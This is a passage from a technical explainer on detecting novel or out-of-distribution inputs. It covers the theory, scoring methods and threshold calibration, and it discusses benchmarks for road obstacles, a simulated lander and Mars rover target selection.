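Garov and Chaudhuri also proved a "no free lunch" theorem for cases in which any combination of inputs might be familiar or novel. For example, a robot might face 3,000 kinds of object, of which 2,000 are safe to wash and 1,000 are not, with no pattern to which is which. After 1,000 examples of safe objects, it has seen at most 1,000 of the safe kinds, and it cannot distinguish the rest from the unsafe ones. If it accepts everything it has not seen, it misses every unsafe object and has a risk of α. If it flags everything it has not seen,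 it rejects at least half the safe objects and has a risk of at least (1 − α)/2. No learner with a fixed number of examples can guarantee a risk below the smaller of these two figures.

The results under different assumptions are:

| Assumption | What it means for a kitchen robot | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs can be identical | The camera cannot see into some mugs | No |
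| They are never identical | The camera always shows some difference, however slight | No |
| They always differ by more than a known amount | A hearing aid always changes the measurements by more than that amount | Yes, and engineers can calculate the number of examples if the familiar inputs have a known range |
| They are never identical, and the density of one kind changes only gradually | Nearly identical safe pictures turn up about equally often | Yes, on the same terms |
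| They are never identical, the familiar ones have a density, and any blend of two familiar inputs is familiar | The average of two safe pictures is also a safe picture | Yes, but no fixed number of examples is always enough |

The assumption that a blend of two ordinary examples is also ordinary suits measurements such as a mug's width and weight, but not pictures. Averaging a picture of a mug on the left with one of a mug on the right produces a picture of two semi-transparent mugs.

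A gap is more plausible, but only if the distances reflect what matters. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison, a turquoise mug is far from a white one, but a hearing aid changes only a small patch of the picture. A τ small enough to catch the hearing aid would require far more examples and would also make the robot stop for the turquoise mug. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that familiar and novel inputs may separate better in the internal features of a suitably trained neural network. Engineers would have to test whether this happens. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises popular detectors for measuring something other than whether an input is OOD.

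These theorems all concern the worst case. Every detector fails in some possible kitchen, but a detector could still work in nearly every real one. Garov and Chaudhuri think that practical detectors may succeed because real data are better behaved than the cases in the proofs. So although the theorems rule out a universal detector that learns only from familiar examples, designers who know something about mugs may still be able to build a good detector for dishwashers.

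### Why improbable inputs are not always novel

A detector can estimate how probable each input is and flag the improbable ones. For continuous measurements, engineers use probability density, which is probability per unit of volume. A generative model, a neural network that learns to imitate its training data, can often estimate the density. However, flagging low-density inputs can fail even if the estimate is perfect.

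Take 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Together they form a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions. At a point *x*, the logarithm of the density is

log p(*x*) = −500 log(2π) − ‖*x*‖²/2

where ‖*x*‖ is the distance from the centre. The density is therefore highest at the centre, where all the measurements are 0. But the square of each measurement averages 1, so ‖*x*‖² averages 1,000, and a typical sample lies about √1,000, or 31.6, from the centre. Nearly all samples lie within about 2 of that distance. The log density there is 1,000/2, or 500, nats lower than at the centre (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The centre is e⁵⁰⁰ times as dense as a typical sample, or about 10²¹⁷ times, yet samples practically never fall near it because the region around it has so little volume.

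If the measurements were the brightness of 1,000 pixels, each compared with its average, the centre would be the average picture, without any of the variation in real ones. This picture would have the highest possible density, so if a faulty camera sent it, a detector that flags low densities would rate it as more familiar than any real picture.

Generative models have a related problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389, so the model gave higher densities to pictures unlike any it had trained on.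 Each picture has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. It did not occur when the researchers trained Glow on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed flagging inputs whose density is unusually high as well as unusually low. This test would flag the average picture in the Gaussian example, because its log density is 500 nats above that of a typical sample. The test detected the unfamiliar pictures in several of the cases where the earlier approach had failed.

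Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, identified a deeper problem, which affects both methods. Density depends on how engineers choose to record the measurements. If they replace *x* with *f*(*x*), where *f* is reversible and so loses no information, the new density is

p_new(*f*(*x*)) = p(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

for a single measurement. The density falls where *f* spreads values apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

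Suppose a robot records the widths of objects, and the probability density is 0.1 per centimetre at 3 cm, the width of a teaspoon, and 0.2 per centimetre at 10 cm, the width of a small bowl. The bowl seems twice as familiar as the teaspoon. Recording the square of the width instead divides each density by twice the width, which gives 0.1/6, or 0.017, for the teaspoon and 0.2/20, or 0.010, for the bowl. The teaspoon now seems more familiar, although the objects and the information about them are the same.

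Le Lan and Dinh proved that some reversible recoding can put inputs in practically any order of density. They also proved that when each input consists of two or more measurements, a recoding can swap the densities of one ordinary input and one outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels in a picture are shades of black and a few are white. A person would pick out the white pixels, but their range of values is so narrow that their density is as high as that of the black pixels. A density detector instead flags a few dark grey pixels that a person would hardly notice.

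One way round this is to divide the density of familiar inputs by a second density for how novel inputs are likely to be distributed. Recoding changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But engineers then have to guess what novel inputs will be like, which they were trying to avoid. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their recoding proof is for continuous measurements and does not carry over directly to inputs with a limited set of values, such as digital pictures. They argue that designers working with such inputs make equally arbitrary choices about which ones to treat as the same.

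### Whether the unexpected is uncomputable

Eric Holloway makes a more sweeping argument in Mind Matters' *What Computers Can't Know*, based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. Holloway reasons that the unexpected is unpredictable, that the unpredictable lacks redundancy, and that the unexpected therefore has high Kolmogorov complexity. Since no program can compute this complexity, he concludes that AI will never be able to tell whether something is unexpected, although people can.

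Holloway is right that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Vitányi (2020) gives a formal proof in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string of digits. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity of at least a billion bits. But the second program might be only a few thousand bits long, and since it prints the string, the string's complexity can be no greater than that length, which is a contradiction.

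Unexpectedness and Kolmogorov complexity are different properties. A sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but it will surprise nobody. A run of 1,000 heads has a very low complexity, yet anyone who saw it would suspect that the coin was unfair. Kolmogorov complexity also takes no account of what an observer has seen before. Television static is just as complex on the hundredth day of watching as on the first, even though it has become familiar.

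Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, measure surprise relative to a distribution P that describes what the observer expects:

δ(*x*) = −log₂ P(*x*) − K(*x* | P*)

The first term is the number of bits that the best code for P would use to describe *x*. The second is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given a description of P. An observation is surprising if the second term is much smaller than the first. For 1,000 heads from a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 bits and the second might be 20, so δ is about 980. For an ordinary sequence, both terms are about 1,000 and δ is close to 0. The chance that P produces an observation with a δ of at least *k* bits is at most 2^−*k*.

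In this formula, greater complexity makes an observation less surprising, which is the reverse of Holloway's premise. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a machine whose sensors are all stuck at the same idle value. The readings are very simple, and would be very improbable if the sensors were working.

No program can compute δ exactly either, because the formula contains K. But Vitányi explains that a program can approximate complexity from above by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest one that prints *x*. The estimate never rises, but no general method can determine how close it is to the true value. Since the formula subtracts K, each shorter description raises the minimum possible value of δ. A computer can therefore gather proof that an observation is surprising, but it cannot always prove that one is ordinary. *Algorithmic tests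 and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) establishes this asymmetry formally.

Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, any given program will miss some surprises. File-compression software cannot find the pattern in the digits of π, for example, even though a short program can print them. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) warns that standard compressors cannot handle pseudo-random or chaotic patterns. If, as Vitányi assumes, natural data rarely contain such patterns, a good compressor comes close to the data's true complexity. People have the same weakness, since hardly anyone would recognise the digits of π starting from the millionth. Holloway offers no evidence that people can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so if recognising surprises required computing it, people could not recognise them either.

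Compressors have proved useful in working detectors. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argued that generative models favour the house numbers because simple pictures get high densities. They corrected for this by subtracting the size of the compressed picture:

score(*x*) = −log₂ p(*x*) − compressed size of *x*

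This has the same form as the formula for δ, with a trained model in place of P and a compressor in place of K. Suppose a compressor needs 5 bits per value for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 3 for a house number. With Glow's averages, the photograph scores 3.464 − 5, or about −1.5, and the house number scores 2.389 − 3, or about −0.6. The house number now has the higher novelty score, as it should. Serrà and colleagues found that their score matched or outperformed existing methods on a wide range of data. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects diffusion models too, and that a similar correction works for them.

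### Setting a threshold from ordinary runs

Whatever score engineers choose, they still need a threshold. Conformal calibration lets them set one from past ordinary runs, without any examples of novelty and without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. They record the novelty score of each of *n* ordinary runs that played no part in training the detector. For a new run, they calculate

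p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

and raise an alarm if p is no greater than the false alarm rate they are willing to accept.

Suppose the programmers have 99 ordinary runs and accept a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the new run scores higher than all 99, p is 0.01 and the robot stops. It also stops if four past runs scored at least as high, since p is then 0.05, but carries on if five did, since p is then 0.06. The robot therefore stops when the new score is among the top five of the 100. If the new run is also ordinary, it is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent, or possibly less if there are ties.

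With *n* ordinary runs, the smallest possible p is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 runs and a rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999. With 50 runs, p cannot fall below about 0.02, so a detector with a limit of 1 per cent would never raise an alarm.

The calculation requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. *ConfHit* (2026) states the same condition for its own use of the method. If engineers calibrate a robot in June and the family uses it on December evenings, glare from the lamps may raise ordinary scores, and the false alarm rate can exceed 5 per cent. Successive moments within one rollout are not exchangeable either, so some researchers use conformal thresholds that vary over a rollout.

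Even when the condition holds, the 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a team has only one such set and may have been unlucky. With 99 runs and a 5 per cent limit, about one team in eleven would have a true false alarm rate above 8 per cent. They developed a stricter calculation that keeps the rate below the limit for a chosen proportion of teams, such as 95 per cent, but the detector may then catch fewer outliers.

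None of this guarantees that the detector will catch anything novel. If the novelty score were a random number unrelated to the camera image, conformal calibration would still limit false alarms to 5 per cent, but the robot would also stop for only 5 per cent of hearing aids. A sensible score can fail in the same way for some unfamiliar objects. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on a 2021 proof of this by Zhang and colleagues. They showed that if different inputs can share the same score, as they nearly always can, some other distribution produces exactly the same spread of scores as the familiar one. For example, if a detector measures only width, a set of unfamiliar objects with the same widths as the crockery would trigger alarms no more often than the crockery does.

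### Why most alarms can be false

Even if a detector catches most anomalies, most of its alarms can be false, because anomalies are rare. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) notes that the probability of an anomaly is slightly above zero in most real settings, but anomalies make up more than half the data in some test sets.

Suppose a robot completes 10,000 runs, of which 10 involve something novel. Its detector has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent:

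| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 509 |

Only 9 of the 509 alarms are real, or about 1.8 per cent. In general, if π is the share of runs that are novel, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Detecting every surprise would barely help, since only 10 of about 510 alarms, or 2 per cent, would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1 per cent would help much more, making about 8 per cent of alarms real. For half of alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent, and conformal calibration would then need at least 1,109 ordinary runs. The detector would also have to still catch nine in ten surprises at the much higher threshold, which conformal calibration cannot ensure.

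Bates and colleagues show how to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. Their procedure examines a batch of results together, which suits a bank reviewing a day's transactions, but a robot holding a mug has to decide before later results are available.

The impact of the 500 false alarms depends on what the robot does after each one. Calling a person 500 times would be intolerable in most homes, but a second look might take only a few seconds. Suppose the robot tilts the mug after every alarm and calls someone only if a second detector also raises an alarm. If that detector has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 25 false alarms and 8 real ones remain, so roughly a quarter of the calls are justified. The robot now misses about two surprises in ten instead of one. The improvement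 would be smaller if both detectors made the same mistakes, for instance if glare on a wet glass triggered both.

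## Tests of detectors on recorded images and sensor data

Researchers test detectors on recordings because theorems about the worst case do not show how well a detector works on real pictures. They fit a detector to familiar examples, run it on a mixture of familiar and novel ones, and compare its scores with labels people supplied. Most of these tests use some version of six standard scores.

### Six ways to score novelty

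Several of the scores start from a neural network that already sorts pictures into classes. Such a network first turns a picture into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. It then turns the features into one number per class, called a logit. A formula called softmax converts the logits *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …)

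The simplest novelty score is 1 minus the maximum softmax probability. If the network gives "mug" a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.01. The energy score uses the same sum without the division:

energy(*x*) = −log(exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …)

This is low when any logit is large. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits, so the two scores can disagree, as in these invented results from a network that knows only mugs, bowls and forks:

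| Picture | Logits (mug, bowl, fork) | 1 − maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White mug | 6, 1, 0 | 0.01 | −6.0 |
| Deep cup with no handle | 5, 5, 0 | 0.50 | −5.7 |
| Hearing aid | 2, −3, −4 | 0.01 | −2.0 |

The cup could be a mug or a bowl, so it gets a high softmax score although it is ordinary crockery. The hearing aid matches all three classes poorly but matches a mug better than the other two, so its softmax score is as low as the white mug's. Energy separates the hearing aid from the crockery here. However, ordinary training does not force the logits for a hearing aid to be small, and if they are large, energy fails too.

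The Mahalanobis score measures distance between features:

novelty(*x*) = min over classes *k* of (f(*x*) − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(*x*) − μₖ)

Here f(*x*) is the picture's features, μₖ is the average for class *k*, and S is the covariance matrix, which gives how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With one feature, this is the squared distance from the average in standard deviations. With two, it also depends on how unusual the combination is. If wide mugs tend to be tall, with a correlation of 0.8, a mug one standard deviation wider and taller than average scores 1.1, while a mug one standard deviation wider and one standard deviation shorter scores 10.

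A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from f(*x*) to a nearby training example, such as the closest or the tenth closest. It does not require each class to form a single oval cluster.

For ensemble disagreement, engineers train *M* networks on different samples of the data and measure the spread of their outputs *y*₁ to *y*_M around the average ȳ:

novelty(*x*) = (‖*y*₁ − ȳ‖² + … + ‖*y*_M − ȳ‖²) / *M*

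Reconstruction error uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. The score is ‖*x* − rebuilt *x*‖². An autoencoder trained only on familiar inputs should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, though a powerful one sometimes rebuilds them well.

| Score | What a high value means |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | The network is unsure which familiar class to choose |
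| Energy | No familiar class has a large logit |
| Mahalanobis | The features are far from every class average, allowing for normal variation |
| Nearest neighbours | Few training examples have similar features |
| Ensemble disagreement | Networks trained on different samples give different outputs |
| Reconstruction error | The autoencoder cannot compress and rebuild the input accurately |

### Why a network that knows cats can miss dogs

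None of these conditions is the same as an input coming from a different source than the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues (presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025), makes this its main argument.

In their clearest example, they trained a network on small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 per cent accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis score to detect photographs of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had needed features that separate cats from vehicles, but none that separate cats from dogs, so the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. A dishwasher robot that has learned only to tell mugs from plates may similarly fail to detect that a flowerpot is unfamiliar.

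Li and colleagues then measured how much of the error came from missing information and how much from poor use of the information available. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and three sets of novel pictures. For each combination they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled features of both familiar and novel pictures. Even with these labelled novel examples, which no real detector has, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets. The researchers treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as error that no score based on those features can avoid. This is an estimate, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

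The other part of the error came from irrelevant features. The researchers looked for the combinations of features that varied most across the familiar and novel pictures together, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. So the networks often had the information needed to detect the novel pictures, but the score gave too much weight to irrelevant features. Engineers cannot make this selection in advance, because it requires examples of the novelty, and it also transfers badly. With one network, the 32 combinations that helped most with one novel set made detection worse on the other two. In the kitchen, the colour of a mug is irrelevant to detecting hearing aids but necessary for detecting a child's water-soluble paint.

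Scores based on logits had a different weakness. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which leaves a network unsure which label to choose. The scores separated these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of familiar pictures, logit-based scores missed more than 60 per cent of novel pictures on average.

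They also tested several proposed remedies. One is outlier exposure, in which engineers add pictures that stand in for novel ones to the training data and train the network to be unsure about them. In a test on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most new kinds of object, but accuracy fell by over 10 per cent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A kitchen robot trained this way might be better at noticing a new kind of object, such as a hearing aid, but worse at handling a familiar one in an unusual colour, such as a turquoise mug.

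Another remedy is an extra class for "anything else". The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines or keyboards than like cups. A subtler problem with ensembles is that their networks agree more as the training data grow, even though a hearing aid is just as novel to a network trained on a million mugs as to one trained on a thousand.

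### What broader training changes

The best reply to this argument is that it applies most strongly to networks trained only on the robot's own classes. Many newer detectors start from networks trained on far more varied pictures, which learn distinctions those classes don't require, including the one between cats and dogs. Li and colleagues agree that extensive training on many classes generally helps. But the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on an internet-scale collection of pictures, still had an unavoidable error of over 5 per cent on their hardest set. A defender can fairly call a detector with an AUROC near 0.95 very useful, but even with this network the practical scores fell well short of the oracle, largely because they still did not isolate the relevant features.

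Engineers can use vision-language models to specify in words what is relevant. CLIP, an influential early model, learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and captions to give a picture and its caption similar features. An engineer can therefore compare a new picture with the phrases "a mug" and "a hearing aid" without collecting photographs of either.

In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) use CLIP to check for unknown objects on roads. Their program outlines the road and looks for gaps in it, where something other than road surface is visible. It cuts out each gap and uses CLIP to compare the patch with 19 descriptions of familiar things, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". It can also use general phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road". If CLIP gives a familiar description a confidence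 above 0.8, the program lowers the patch's novelty score to 0.05. Otherwise it raises the score to 0.99. The method requires no retraining or examples of strange objects, and it beat the earlier method it extends on most measures.

The network behind such a detector may well have been trained on thousands of images of hearing aids. In that case, the program tests whether an object is on the list for this task, which is often more useful to a robot than testing whether the object is new. The general phrases work like the catch-all rule in a hand-written program, but they apply to whatever CLIP has learned to associate with the word "unexpected".

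CLIP can only classify the image patches it receives, so if the program cuts out a whole mug with a hearing aid at the bottom, the best-matching label may still be "a mug". Training on text as well as images is not always an advantage. One team working on road obstacles found that features from DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, represented unknown objects better than CLIP's did.

### Unknown obstacles on roads

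*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews road-obstacle detectors that give every pixel a novelty score. These detectors usually start from a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes such as road, car and person. Researchers then test them on obstacles outside those classes.

The review compares methods on two tests. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 pictures, some taken at night or in snow, containing 388 obstacles of 31 kinds. The version of LostAndFound used in the review has 1,043 pictures containing 1,709 obstacles of only seven kinds, and its streets and lighting resemble those of Cityscapes.

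Obstacles cover so few pixels that AUROC can look excellent while most flagged pixels are false alarms. Researchers therefore prefer average precision, which is the share of flagged pixels that really belong to obstacles, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of them. They also report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of obstacle pixels. Here are some of the results, in per cent:

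| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan: average precision | SegmentMeIfYouCan: false alarms | LostAndFound: average precision | LostAndFound: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble uncertainty | 1.1 | 77.2 | 2.9 | 82.0 |
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 16.6 | 30.1 | 33.2 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 0.3 | 85.1 | 4.5 |
| UEM | 94.4 | 0.1 | 81.0 | 1.5 |
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.1 | 79.3 | 22.6 |

The two standard scores do badly, as Li and colleagues would predict, but the newer methods are far better. RbA, short for "rejected by all", starts from a network that proposes regions of the picture and rates how well each one fits each class. For a given pixel, let *q*ₖ be the combined rating for class *k*. The novelty score is

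−(tanh(*q*₁) + tanh(*q*₂) + …)

where tanh squeezes each rating into the range from 0 to 1. Softmax probabilities have to add up to 1, so some class always gets a share. These ratings do not, so a lost tyre can score low on all 19. Even so, RbA's false alarm rate is about 0.1 per cent on one test and 22.6 per cent on the other. An engineer who had seen only the first result would badly misjudge the second.

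Outlier exposure helps a great deal on roads. Shoeb and colleagues pasted everyday objects from another picture collection into one network's training scenes. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, the average precision of a softmax-based score rose from 43 to 82 per cent, but the network became about 2 points worse at labelling ordinary street scenes. That loss cannot be compared directly with the larger one in the CIFAR-10 test, which was for objects whose appearance had changed. Shoeb and colleagues also ask whether an object still counts as unknown once a network has trained on outliers.

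Scores have since levelled off. In *LARAD* (July 2026), Mu, Chen and Xu list a best average precision of 95.3 per cent on the same obstacle track, almost the same as RbA's. They argue that detectors mostly react to odd textures and therefore miss familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone or rubbish bin in the driving lane.

To teach a network to take an object's location into account, the researchers made over 6,000 training pictures by cutting objects out of the background of street scenes and placing them on the road. Adding these pictures raised average precision on another test, RoadAnomaly, from 92.1 to 94.1 per cent. This modest gain depended on people deciding beforehand that such objects do not belong on a road. The finished detector still raised false alarms for a carriage and some distant mountains. On a set of mostly small obstacles it reached 77.8 per cent, compared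 with 93.6 per cent for PixOOD.

A low false alarm rate per pixel can still mean frequent false alarms for a car. LARAD's rate on the obstacle track is 0.07 per cent. If the road fills a third of a 1920 × 1080 image, that is an average of about 480 falsely flagged pixels per image. They might all lie along the edges of real obstacles, where they do no harm, or they might form a phantom object in every image.

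The tests also make the task easier than it is in driving. Both count only pixels on the road, so the detector does not have to identify the road itself. When they count whole obstacles, they discard detected regions smaller than 50 pixels, which hides scattered false alarms and may also hide correct detections of small debris. For SegmentMeIfYouCan, the evaluators choose the threshold using the correct answers, which a car would not have while driving.

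Many robots also carry lidar, a scanner that measures distances with a laser. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated test for spotting unknown objects in lidar data from roads. By November 2026, *ReinSeg* (2026) could use one called STU, which contains about 194 million laser points. Of these, 87,499 belong to anomalies, or about one in 2,200.

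### Faults in a simulated lander

A robot also has to notice when its sensors or motors start behaving differently. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested this with a simple computer game in which a policy lands a spacecraft. The policy receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing.

The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 ordinary runs and tested them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs each. Every fault began a third of the way through the run. They edited some faults into recordings afterwards. Others they applied while the game was running, because a faulty engine changes where the lander goes next. The detectors scored the finished recordings in both cases. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector for each fault:

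| Fault | What changed | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors in every reading | 0.999 |
| Shuffled readings | Some readings swapped between moments | 0.999 |
| Sensor dropout | Some readings became zero | 0.998 |
| Sudden shift | Readings moved to a new range and varied more | 0.997 |
| Changed dynamics | Every movement became larger | 0.927 |
| Stuck actuator | The lander kept repeating one action | 0.919 |
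| Gradual drift | Movements slowly became larger | 0.869 |
| Delayed readings | The recording showed earlier states | 0.697 |
| Changed action effect | Movements became larger only when the main engine was chosen | 0.636 |

Corrupted readings are easy to catch because they look unlike anything in the ordinary runs. A delayed reading is harder to catch because it shows an ordinary state that the lander was in up to ten steps earlier. To notice the delay, a detector has to compare the reading with the actions taken since. A fault that affects only one action is also hard to catch because the robot behaves normally most of the time. For example, a motor in a kitchen arm might push too hard only when lifting.

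The best detector for these two faults uses several networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Its score is the smallest error among a set of sampled predictions. It had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, so it was good at ranking faulty moments above ordinary ones, but it raised alarms too late to be useful or not at all. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score on a separate set of ordinary data, and scores in faulty runs often stayed below that. When the effect of actions changed, it raised no alarm in the 334 steps after the fault began. When the dynamics changed, it took 297 steps on average, while a detector that tracks simple statistics over a short window took 27 and had nearly as good an AUROC.

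Detection depends as much on the size of a fault as on its type. The prediction detector had an AUROC of 0.927 when each movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but 0.608 when each was 1.15 times.

One detector in the benchmark was mostly detecting that time had passed. Its AUROC was about 0.90 when the researchers compared its scores before and after each fault began, but its scores also rose late in ordinary runs. When they compared faulty and ordinary runs at the same point in the run, its AUROC fell to 0.54.

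These results come from one game with eight clean numbers, and the table uses the detector that performed best on each fault. A real robot's engineers would have to choose a detector before knowing which fault would occur.

### Choosing rocks on Mars

AEGIS, the targeting software that comes close to Tyson's description of robots, runs on Curiosity and Perseverance and selects rocks for a laser that measures their composition. After a drive, the rover photographs its surroundings. A program called Rockster traces edges in the picture to outline candidate targets, and AEGIS calculates properties such as each outline's size, shape, smoothness and brightness. AEGIS then ranks the targets by how closely they match a "signature" that scientists on Earth have already supplied, such as large and pale, and the rover points its laser at the best one or two.

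AEGIS works well for choosing the Curiosity rover's laser targets. Before AEGIS, Curiosity sometimes fired its laser at a preset angle while it waited for instructions, and it hit soil half the time, according to NASA JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) reports that AEGIS chose the preferred material more than 93 per cent of the time over 2.5 km of new terrain, compared with about 24 per cent expected without it.

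AEGIS has also led to unexpected findings. NASA JPL credits it with selecting the target where Curiosity's laser instrument measured its highest chlorine concentration up to that time. On Perseverance, it selected the first silica-rich material found in Jezero crater that had formed in an ancient hydrothermal system. AEGIS chose these rocks by their appearance and could not detect that their composition was unusual. Scientists discovered this from the instrument measurements.

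*Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues, 2020) tested whether software could deliberately choose unusual rocks. The researchers collected 6,005 targets that Rockster had outlined in Curiosity's black-and-white navigation pictures between 2016 and 2019. Francis, who worked on AEGIS, marked 108 early targets, from 28 Martian days, that the science team might have found novel, such as rocks with pale veins or plate-like layers. For each of those days, the researchers gave each method only the targets from earlier days and counted how many of its top two choices Francis had marked, for a highest possible total of 54.

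They compared five methods:

- An isolation forest repeatedly splits the targets at a random value of a random feature. An unusual target ends up alone after fewer splits, so the number of splits, averaged over 100 sets of random splits, gives the novelty score.
- Principal component analysis builds a compact model of earlier targets and uses the reconstruction error as the score.
- DEMUD does the same, but adds each target it selects to the model, so that it does not keep choosing the same kind of rock.
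- RX uses the Mahalanobis distance from earlier targets.
- Local RX compares each pixel with its surroundings, which helps it find small veins.

The isolation forest found 34 of the 54, and the other four found 32 or 33. AEGIS found 23 and random choice averaged 14.5. Each method's result is for the set of features that suited it best. The isolation forest found its 34 with nine measurements of brightness and shape. With seven simple brightness statistics, it found 23, the same as AEGIS, and RX found only 21. The choice of features therefore mattered more than the choice between the leading methods, as it did on ImageNet.

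A related study, *Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target Selection*, applied the same five methods to 6,630 candidate targets from the same period. In its first three scenarios, Local RX prioritised novel targets most often, followed by DEMUD and AEGIS.

Some of the mistakes in the 2020 test show the difference between novelty and importance. Several methods chose a layered rock that was unusual but far from the rover and partly under sand, so the laser would probably have missed it. Others chose several rocks that Rockster had merged into one odd-looking outline. The test also used only days with at least one novel target, and every method always made two choices, so it did not measure whether software can tell when a picture contains nothing unusual.

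Rockster can also make a novelty score useless by failing to outline the unusual object. *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images* (Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2021) tested the methods on pictures of two dark meteorites. In the black-and-white picture, Rockster did not outline the meteorites, so no method could choose them. In a colour picture of the same scene, every method's top choice was on a meteorite.

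Researchers have also tested autoencoders on Mars pictures, though not in these comparisons. In *Novelty Detection for Multispectral Images with Application to Planetary Exploration*, Kerner, Wellington and colleagues (2019) used pictures from Curiosity's mast camera, which records several wavelengths of light. They mapped the reconstruction error instead of adding it up, so a scientist could see which part of the picture was unusual and at which wavelengths. The map is a first step towards saying what is new about a rock, though a person still has to interpret it.

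*Novelty detection in rover-based planetary surface images using autoencoders* (2026) found that variational autoencoders suit searching images back on Earth, because they caught a high share of novel Martian scenes and people there can dismiss false alarms. It found convolutional autoencoders better suited to a rover choosing what to send over a limited radio link, because they raised fewer false alarms.

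Novelty ranking does not appear to have run on a Mars rover by late 2026. In the 2021 meteorite study, it was still a proposed addition to AEGIS. The work closest to routine use was done on Earth, where Horton, Kerner and colleagues (2021) integrated novelty detection into the Mastcam team's work with images Curiosity had already sent back, as described in *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis*. *AI for Science in Space*, published in October 2026, describes rovers that use profiles to select targets while scientists decide whether something unexpected deserves a closer look.

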